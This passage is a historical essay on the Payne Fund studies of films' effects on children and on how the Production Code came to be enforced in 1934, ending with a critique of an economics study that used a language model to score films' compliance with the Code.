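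Two of the smaller experiments bear on ideas behind the Code. *Alibi*, a gangster film that a big city's censors had barred as antisocial, had no measurable effect on children's views on punishing criminals. The 240 children who saw *Street of Chance* judged gambling more harshly afterward, although its hero was a likeable gambler, which on Lord's theory should have made gambling more acceptable.

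### Sleep, pulse and memory

Samuel Renshaw tested whether an evening at the movies disturbed children's sleep. *Sleep Motility as an Index of Motion-Picture Influence* describes a device under the bedsprings that recorded each movement on a paper tape. His subjects were about 170 children at the Ohio Bureau of Juvenile Research, where meals and bedtimes were regular. He recorded each child for 15 or more ordinary nights, then sent groups to an early evening show and recorded more ordinary nights afterward. The groups saw 58 films in all. For comparison, he also tested the effects of coffee, short nights and a two-hour car ride through the city.

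Kellogg reports that restlessness during sleep rose by an average of 26 percent in boys and 14 percent in girls after a film, while an evening of window-shopping made no difference. Individual children varied widely. After *Billy the Kid*, only one boy in fifteen moved at least 50 percent more than usual, but two thirds of the girls did. The controls were impressive for the time, but the Bureau held children for observation before placing them elsewhere or sending them home, so they may not have slept like children in their own beds. Restlessness is also only an indirect sign of harm. Renshaw recommended only that highly sensitive or unstable children go rarely and see carefully chosen films.

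At the University of Iowa, Christian Ruckmick and Wendell Dysinger measured viewers' excitement as they watched films. Viewers sat with two fingers in salt solution while a galvanometer recorded changes in the skin's electrical resistance, and some also wore a pulse recorder. Ruckmick's *How Motion Pictures Affect the Attitudes and Emotions of Children* (1932) reports 755 records, 180 of them from real theaters. The normal pulse was 75 to 80, and one viewer's reached 166. Kellogg adds that during a slapstick comedy, adolescents reacted about twice as strongly as adults, and children under twelve three times as strongly.

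Dysinger thought sitting still while so excited was bad for children's health, but the instruments had not tested this. Ruckmick was convinced that children under twelve did not perceive some kinds of events on screen. This gives some support to Joy's policy at the SRC of handling adult subjects so indirectly that innocent viewers would miss them.

P. W. Holaday and George Stoddard, also at Iowa, studied memory and found that children took in a great deal from films. Stoddard explains in *Measuring the Effect of Motion Pictures on the Intellectual Content of Children* that an early test made children remember a film better and spoiled any later test, so the researchers tested separate groups matched for school grade, intelligence and reading ability. In Kellogg's summary, eight- and nine-year-olds remembered 60 percent as much as adults the next day, and six weeks later second and third graders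 still remembered 91 percent of what they had learned. They absorbed errors just as readily. According to Kellogg, the western *Fighting Caravans* taught them about a tank car of kerosene crossing the prairie in 1861, before either tank cars or kerosene existed. The tests measured only whether children remembered a scene, not whether they approved of it.

### Autobiographies and matched groups

Herbert Blumer, a Chicago sociologist, asked students to write histories of their own moviegoing. He and Philip Hauser collected similar accounts from delinquents and criminals. According to Kellogg, 61 percent of 458 high-school writers remembered a film that had terrified them. Many described copying clothes, manners and ways of making love from films. Among truants and boys with behavior problems, 55 percent said that gangster pictures had made them want to do what the gangsters did.

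These accounts are good evidence of what young people noticed and how they explained themselves, but much weaker evidence of causes. Blumer considered the work exploratory and did not compare films with other influences, and boys in reformatories had an obvious reason to blame the movies. The Bioscope's *Movies and conduct* (2008) treats the recollections as valuable film history but traces the questions to a fear of the young.

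Frank Shuttleworth and Mark May of Yale tried to measure the effect of moviegoing in general. From nearly 6,000 children they picked 516 who went often and 543 who went rarely, and matched the groups for age, sex, grade, intelligence and home background. Shuttleworth reports in *Measuring the Influence of Motion-Picture Attendance on Conduct and Attitudes* that the frequent filmgoers did worse on most measures. They had lower marks, cooperated less and were less honest at school, though equally honest elsewhere.

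He then declined to blame the films. He could trace only four of the 37 differences between the groups directly to the movies, including a stronger belief that most policemen torture suspects. Another 24 might come partly from selection, since bored or restless children would choose to go more often. He admitted that his results described the kind of child movies attract almost as well as they measured the movies' influence. He came closer than any of the other researchers to answering the Council's original question, but concluded that he could not tell.

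### The films' dates and the Code

None of this is evidence of whether the studios obeyed the Code. The researchers planned their program in 1928, more than a year before anyone drafted the Code, and many of the films they used also predate it. *Four Sons* dates from 1928, and *Alibi* and *The Valiant* from 1929. The earliest tests in *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* used *The Jazz Singer*, from 1927. *All Quiet on the Western Front* opened within weeks of the Code's ratification, so Universal had made it without the new rules. *The Criminal Code*, from January 1931, is the main exception in the table above. Ruckmick's theater films, such as *The Yellow Ticket*, also came out under the Code, but he used them to measure viewers' excitement.

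Dale's theme counts do not show whether films broke the Code, because the Code allowed crime and adultery as subjects. His sample of 115 also mixes films from before and after March 1930. The analysis of punishment is more relevant, since the Code forbade sympathy for crime. Kellogg names five films with unpunished crimes. *Devil May Care* and *The Rogue Song* came out before the Code, and the other three, including *The Miracle Woman*, came out after it. A critic could fairly ask how the SRC had passed those three. But the Code did not require the law to catch every criminal, so whether they broke it depends on where each film directed the audience's sympathy.

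Charles Peters of Pennsylvania State College used another approach, which Charters outlines. He had groups such as ministers, factory workers and young society women rate examples of conduct, and then placed film scenes on the resulting scales. This could show whether a scene fell below a particular group's standards, but not whether it breached the Code, which didn't depend on those groups' judgments.

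### Forman's version

Most people first learned of the research from Henry James Forman, a former news editor of the *Literary Digest*. *McCall's* magazine began publishing his account in September 1932, before any of the scientific volumes appeared. *Motion Picture Reviews* (1933) recommended his book while the detailed reports were still forthcoming. *Our Movie Made Children* (Forman, 1933) had chapter titles such as "The path to delinquency" and "Movie-made criminals". Maltby says that Forman reproduced the most sensational confessions from the autobiographies Blumer had collected. Forman also consulted a New York neurologist, who compared the effects of frightening films to shell shock, though no Payne Fund experiment had tested that claim.

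Others besides Forman exaggerated. Kellogg wrote that children who saw *The Valiant* promptly turned against the death penalty, although Peterson and Thurstone had found no significant change. Charters himself declared that every picture a child sees has a measurable influence, but his colleagues' results for *Alibi* contradict this. In May 1933 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Effect of Movies on Child Found Bad", which Pessimists Archive reproduces.

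Maltby's summary is closer to the evidence. Films could stir emotions and change attitudes, but the effect depended on a child's age and social situation, and films mostly reinforced familiar ideas. But some of the biggest shifts, which may be the most informative results, came when a film dealt with people the children had hardly ever met. Thurstone had his work printed privately in 1932 as *The Effect of Motion Pictures on the Social Attitudes of High School Children*, and later cited that edition instead of the official one. Lloyd Gordon Ward, who put both versions online, suspects that Thurstone didn't want readers to connect it with the rest of the series.

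The main rebuttal came too late to help Hays in 1933. Mortimer Adler, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, argued in *Art and Prudence* (1937) that the studies had not shown that films corrupted the young. Raymond Moley, a former adviser to President Roosevelt, made the same argument for general readers in *Are We Movie Made?* (1938). Moley was not neutral, since he later wrote an admiring history of the Hays Office. But the objection that the studies had not established cause was sound, and Shuttleworth had already made it about his own data.

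Decades later, Jowett, Jarvie and Fuller drew on newly found records for *Children and the Movies*. They separate the researchers' work from the campaign that used it, treat the research as a landmark of early social science, and print in full Paul Cressey's long-missing manuscript on the community as a setting for moviegoing.

### Why Hays was afraid

As early as August 1931, a year before the *McCall's* articles, Hays expected the studies to do far more damage than anything the Federal Council of Churches could publish, and he conceded that "some of the attacks cannot be defended". The MPPDA had dismissed claims in the 1920s that films caused delinquency, but now university researchers were making them. Short had also recruited prominent people to the Motion Picture Research Council who could lobby in Washington.

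The Code had also weakened the industry's best reply, Thalberg's earlier argument about whether films influenced audiences or audiences influenced films. By adopting the Code, the companies had accepted in print that a film could affect its viewers' morals. They could still dispute the size of the effect, but that was awkward to argue with psychologists while the gangster and sex films were playing.

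The publicity also came at a bad time for Hays, who was trying to fend off new taxes and federal control in the months around the Reaffirmation of March 1933. The Council's demand for federal regulation suited the independent theater owners, who had been asking for it since 1929.

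## What changed in 1934, and how far the films changed

Breen got outside pressure on the industry from the Catholic bishops, and he helped organize it while the MPPDA was paying his salary. The bishops suited him because, unlike most Protestant critics, they did not want government regulation of films. They thought the state should not teach morals, so they preferred to make the industry enforce its own Code.

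### Breen and the bishops

In 1933 the film companies had to negotiate a code of fair competition with the National Recovery Administration (NRA), a New Deal agency whose industry codes had the force of law. Catholic campaigners hoped to write the Production Code into it, but Maltby reports that they got only a general pledge to maintain moral standards. Meanwhile Breen was working with Quigley, Father Lord and Wilfrid Parsons, the Jesuit who edited *America*, to organize a "national protest week" in which large numbers of Catholics would stay away from theaters. They wanted the protest because they thought Hays could do nothing with producers who refused to cooperate.

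In late August Breen persuaded John Cantwell, the bishop of Los Angeles, to propose that the American bishops condemn bad films at their November meeting. Parsons arranged for the pope's new representative in the United States, Archbishop Amleto Cicognani, to call for a campaign before the bishops met, which made it awkward for them to do nothing. Breen and Quigley had gone over the speech with Cicognani, according to Doherty. In November the bishops set up a committee on motion pictures under Archbishop John McNicholas of Cincinnati. Breen and Quigley advised Parsons, who advised the committee.

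Breen formally replaced Wingate as head of the SRC on February 5, 1934. The government had some influence on the change. Sol Rosenblatt, the NRA official responsible for the film industry, had visited Hollywood the week before and met Joy, Wingate and Breen. He told film advertisers that he opposed government regulation of film content, but that the industry would be in trouble if it ignored the signs. *Variety* reported that Breen had strongly impressed Rosenblatt.

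Within about two months Breen had rejected six films, as many as Joy and Wingate together had rejected in the previous three years. The studios gave in on four and appealed the other two to juries of producers, which overruled Breen both times. One was MGM's *Queen Christina*, in which Greta Garbo's queen, dressed as a man, shares a bed at a snowbound inn with a Spanish envoy. Breen wanted the whole bedroom sequence cut because he thought it made illicit sex look beautiful and permissible. The producer, Walter Wanger, had listened politely to the SRC's advice on the script but ignored it. The film was already playing in New York when the jury met.

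Doherty takes these cases as proof that producers would never condemn a colleague's film. But according to Maltby, a jury rejected MGM's new Tarzan picture in April. Breen could not rely on the juries, though he could sometimes win.

### The Legion and Philadelphia

In March Breen drew up a plan for the bishops' committee to threaten boycotts in Philadelphia, Chicago and about half a dozen other large cities where a major company owned many theaters. On April 11 the committee announced the Legion of Decency, which at first had no permanent organization. Catholics signed a pledge, or recited it together at Mass, to see only films that did not "offend decency and Christian morality". *Variety* thought half of the country's 20 million Catholics might enlist, but Doherty says the signers were hard to count and no one could check whether they kept their word.

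Throughout May, Breen sent the studio heads almost daily bulletins about the Legion, without telling them that he had helped plan it. The committee met on May 20, and soon afterward a boycott began in Philadelphia, where Cardinal Dougherty ordered Catholics to avoid every film, decent or not. Warner Bros., the last major company holding out against Breen, owned many theaters in the city.

Receipts in Philadelphia fell by 40 percent, according to reports at the time. That figure circulated during a campaign to frighten producers, so it may be too high. Doherty believes the Legion sharply reduced receipts in Catholic cities across the country. Maltby says the only sizable boycott was in Philadelphia, and that the Legion did more harm through bad publicity. The Philadelphia boycott came only weeks before the companies gave in, so it probably influenced their decision, even if few other cities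 followed.

Maltby also thinks Hays went along with Breen's activities and used them to get powers over the studios that he could not have demanded himself. If he is right, Breen was deceiving the producers more than Hays, his own boss. Maltby's claim is hard to prove because everyone involved had reason to hide it, but the terms did suit Hays. The campaign's organizers kept the bishops away from block booking, the practice the big companies most wanted to protect, and the bishops disclaimed any wish to run the industry's business. Hays also refused a proposal to replace the producers' jury with a committee of Catholic laymen.

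### The new rules

On June 13 the MPPDA's board held an emergency meeting in New York. It renamed the SRC the Production Code Administration (PCA), gave Breen more staff and abolished the jury. Breen and Quigley then traveled to Cincinnati to present the terms to the bishops' committee, which they had been advising for months. The two sides reached an agreement on June 21.

Maltby says the bishops asked for one addition, a $25,000 fine, which the board accepted on July 3 but did not publicize. Doherty puts the fine in the June 13 resolution. Maltby's version is probably better, since he gives a separate date for the board's decision. The Hollywood producers accepted the arrangement on July 11 after a tense six-hour meeting, and it took effect on July 15.

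| | 1930 rules | Rules from July 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Scripts voluntary; finished films compulsory, at least on paper | Scripts and finished films both compulsory, as they had been since September 1931 |
| Appeal | To a jury of other producers, then to the MPPDA's board | To the MPPDA's board only |
| Release | No certificate | No member company may release a film without a PCA certificate |
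| Penalty | None known | A $25,000 fine |

The requirement to submit scripts changed least in 1934. Doherty counts the review of scripts before filming as one of that year's two main reforms, but the association had already made studios submit them in the tightening of 1931. Maltby points out that even under the new rules, Breen could not forbid a script. He had to comment on each one within 72 hours, and his comments were formally advice. Studios took the advice because Breen would later decide whether the finished film got a certificate.

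A producer who disagreed with Breen now had to persuade the heads of the companies in New York, who would not need a colleague to approve their own films the following month. The same board had let Paramount go ahead with *She Done Him Wrong* in 1932, so sending appeals there would have achieved little if its members had still been willing to make exceptions. By July 1934 they were much more afraid of the consequences. Harry Warner wired his studio in California to make whatever changes Breen asked for, and said he would fire anyone who refused, including his own brother.

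### The certificate and the fine

The certificate gave the company heads a practical way to hold their studios to the agreement. The MPPDA's members controlled most distribution and many of the first-run theaters. A studio boss who wanted to defy Breen would have had to get an uncertified film past his own company's distributors. Independent producers who relied on the majors for distribution also needed a certificate. Doherty adds that Eastern loans for making films now depended on PCA approval.

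The association had used this kind of pressure once before, on Howard Hughes, who needed United Artists to distribute *Scarface*, and the 1934 rules extended it to every film.

Lord had long wanted the Code to carry a penalty, and people later assumed that the fine made the Code work. Maltby calls the fine window dressing, and the MPPDA never tried to collect it. Doing so would probably have broken the antitrust laws, since competitors would have been jointly punishing a company for releasing a product. The companies had worked for twelve years to keep those laws away from their theaters and were unlikely to risk them over one film. The certificate also depended on an agreement among competitors, but a company could honor it quietly by not releasing a film, whereas a fine might have ended up in court.

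The association also announced publicly that it would let theater owners cancel any film released before July 15 that had drawn "a genuine protest on moral grounds". Many people wrongly took this to mean that the companies had suspended block booking, and the offer got more press coverage and more praise than the creation of the PCA.

### What happened to the films

Mae West's third starring picture for Paramount, *It Ain't No Sin*, went through the SRC as the rules were changing, so it is a useful test of how much the changes mattered. Breen rejected it on June 2. Within four days Paramount had re-edited it heavily enough for him to pass it. Then, on June 22, the day after the agreement in Cincinnati, New York's censors rejected it, and it went back to Hollywood for more work. It got its certificate in August and came out as *Belle of the Nineties*. According to Maltby, Paramount's cuts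 and revisions that summer were much less drastic than those of the first week of June. Breen had therefore won his most important concessions on the film while the producers' jury still existed.

Other evidence suggests that Breen had gained control before July. By March he was reporting a "definite willingness to do the right thing" at Fox, RKO, Universal and Columbia, and some progress at Paramount. Late that month the board agreed that the company heads in New York should get copies of his letters to the studios, which made it harder for a production chief to ignore them. Breen's reports described his own success, but in May Lord, who had been one of the industry's harshest critics, congratulated him on the general standard of new films.

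The changes of July 1934 still had an effect. The companies held back several finished films to rework them, including Jean Harlow's *100% Pure*, which became *The Girl from Missouri*. They withdrew some films that were already playing, and over the next few years Breen refused to certify many older ones for reissue. MGM had to give up filming James M. Cain's crime novel *The Postman Always Rings Twice*. In August Breen told Hays that in two and a half years of reports he had never seen acceptable scripts outnumber questionable ones so clearly. Maltby attributes this mainly to the studios no longer submitting problem scripts.

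Studios also had a commercial reason to change. RKO released *Little Women* in late November 1933, five months before the bishops announced the Legion, and promoted it by mail to schoolteachers. Despite the late release, *Motion Picture Herald* ranked it fourth among the year's hits. Hays had urged producers for years to make respectable pictures for families who seldom went to the movies, but most earlier attempts had lost money. Other companies now followed RKO's example with films based on classic novels and the lives of historical figures, which they marketed with study guides for schools. By the end of 1934 a recovery was under way, led by the neighborhood theaters, where Shirley Temple was soon the biggest star.

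The studios kept hinting at sex. Maltby argues that Breen insisted on plots with a clear moral but allowed considerable doubt about what had happened between two characters. In *Camille* (1936), viewers cannot easily tell when or how Garbo's courtesan sins. *Bachelor Mother* (1939) is a comedy about two innocent people whom everybody takes for a baby's parents. Joy had recommended this method in the 1920s, and Maltby considers the later films its most successful examples. It sometimes failed, as when the PCA had Paramount cut a shot of a rainy doorway from *The Devil Is a Woman* (1935) because it took the image as a hint that a character was a prostitute.

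### The historians' dispute

Hays and Raymond Moley gave the first full account of these years. Moley wrote that the Code had brought no notable improvement in films between 1930 and 1933. In their version, the Depression drove producers back to their old habits until Breen and the Legion of Decency rescued the industry. Hays was a little more careful, warning in his memoirs that it would be too simple to say the companies adopted the Code and promptly forgot it.

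Both men had an interest in making 1934 look like a clean break. Maltby describes a meeting that summer where the companies' publicity chiefs concluded that the industry should make a show of atonement. The worse the earlier films looked, the more impressive the reform would seem, and the easier it would be to argue that federal regulation was unnecessary. The industry therefore had little reason to mention Joy and Wingate's earlier work.

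Robert Sklar, writing in the early 1970s, kept the same dates but admired the films that Moley had deplored. He called the early 1930s a "Golden Age of Turbulence", in which Hollywood challenged traditional ideas about sex, manners and the law. Doherty broadly shares this view. He describes the period up to July 15, 1934 as one of "relative screen freedom". The qualifier is important because he also says that the SRC and New York's censors badly mangled *Baby Face*.

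Maltby, Lea Jacobs and Ruth Vasey give a different account, based on archives that opened to scholars after Sklar wrote. Jacobs finds that studios and censors negotiated constantly, and that an offensive idea could survive if the film left its meaning uncertain. Vasey calls this the "principle of deniability", because a producer could always claim that the viewer had imagined the offense. In his 2003 essay Maltby goes further and calls the changes of July 1934 "mainly cosmetic", because the association had tightened its practice at least three times since 1931 and gave Breen no new power to cut or ban films. This understates the change, since Breen could now withhold a certificate without producers overruling him, and Maltby's earlier chapter describes drastic changes to films that summer.

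### Testing the accounts

The best numerical evidence that enforcement grew stricter is the 30 to 50 percent fall in the censor boards' cuts. But that figure covers only the Code's first year and a half, not 1932 and 1933, when Paramount hired Mae West. It also measures the removal of single lines and gestures, which was the part of the job Joy did best, while by April 1931 Lord was complaining about whole stories. The fall in cuts is good evidence that the SRC had an effect, but it does little to show that the studios obeyed the Code's general principles.

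Breen rejected six films in two months, as many as Joy and Wingate had rejected in three years. But a rejection meant that negotiation had failed, and Joy could spend months changing a film, as he did with *Scarface*, without ever formally rejecting it. The figures show that Breen was much readier to refuse a film, but they probably exaggerate how lenient Joy and Wingate had been.

Maltby faulted Sklar's account for relying on only one percent of Hollywood's output. He estimates that books and television seasons have since made the group of well-known "pre-Code" films perhaps ten times larger. That is still only about a tenth of the output, and the films are not a representative sample because critics and programmers mostly pick them for being daring. But one percent of the titles may have sold far more than one percent of the tickets. The 24 films about illicit sex that worried Joy in September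 1932 were among the most prominent then in production. Maltby's figure also does not show whether the other 99 percent followed the Code.

Two economists, Jia and Strömberg (2025), made a much broader comparison in *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production*. They used a regression-discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump at a cutoff date that a gradual trend would not produce. They compared American films with films from other countries, which the new rules should have affected much less. The American films' compliance with the Code rose sharply after 1935 and stayed high for two decades. This is the strongest evidence that the films changed, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the events of 1934 were mostly symbolic.

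The method has weaknesses, however. According to a post by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025), also titled *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production*, the economists had a language model rate how well each story complied with the Code, using plot summaries from the film database IMDb. *Baby Face* scored 2, partly because the model found no moral punishment in it. *All About Eve*, a 1950 drama about a scheming actress, scored 8 because it shows bad behavior and condemns it.

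The score for *Baby Face* is a little worrying because the released version does punish the couple, in an ending that Warner Bros. added to satisfy the censors. Either the summaries left this out or the model did not count it. The film is also famous for its immorality, which may have influenced the people who wrote the summaries, and perhaps the model. If the scoring regularly missed changes that Joy and Wingate had obtained, films from before 1934 would look less compliant than they were, and the jump in compliance would look too big.

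The timing doesn't settle the dispute either. Breen was already running the SRC when work began on many of the films released in 1935, so a rise that year could reflect his arrival as much as the July rules. Such a rise is also compatible with no improvement or slow improvement over the previous four years. The foreign films help to rule out a worldwide change in taste, but not causes specific to the United States, such as the success of *Little Women* or the recovery of the neighborhood theaters.

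Jia and Strömberg also found changes that the Code did not require. Leading characters became less likely to be women or working class, and the films' politics became more conservative. Compliance rose partly because stories within each genre became cleaner, and partly because studios made fewer dramas, which tended to comply less, and more westerns and action films. This fits what Breen told Hays in August 1934 about the scripts reaching his office. The studios had begun to avoid stories likely to cause trouble, including many of the dramas about kept women and fallen wives that had given actresses their leading parts.
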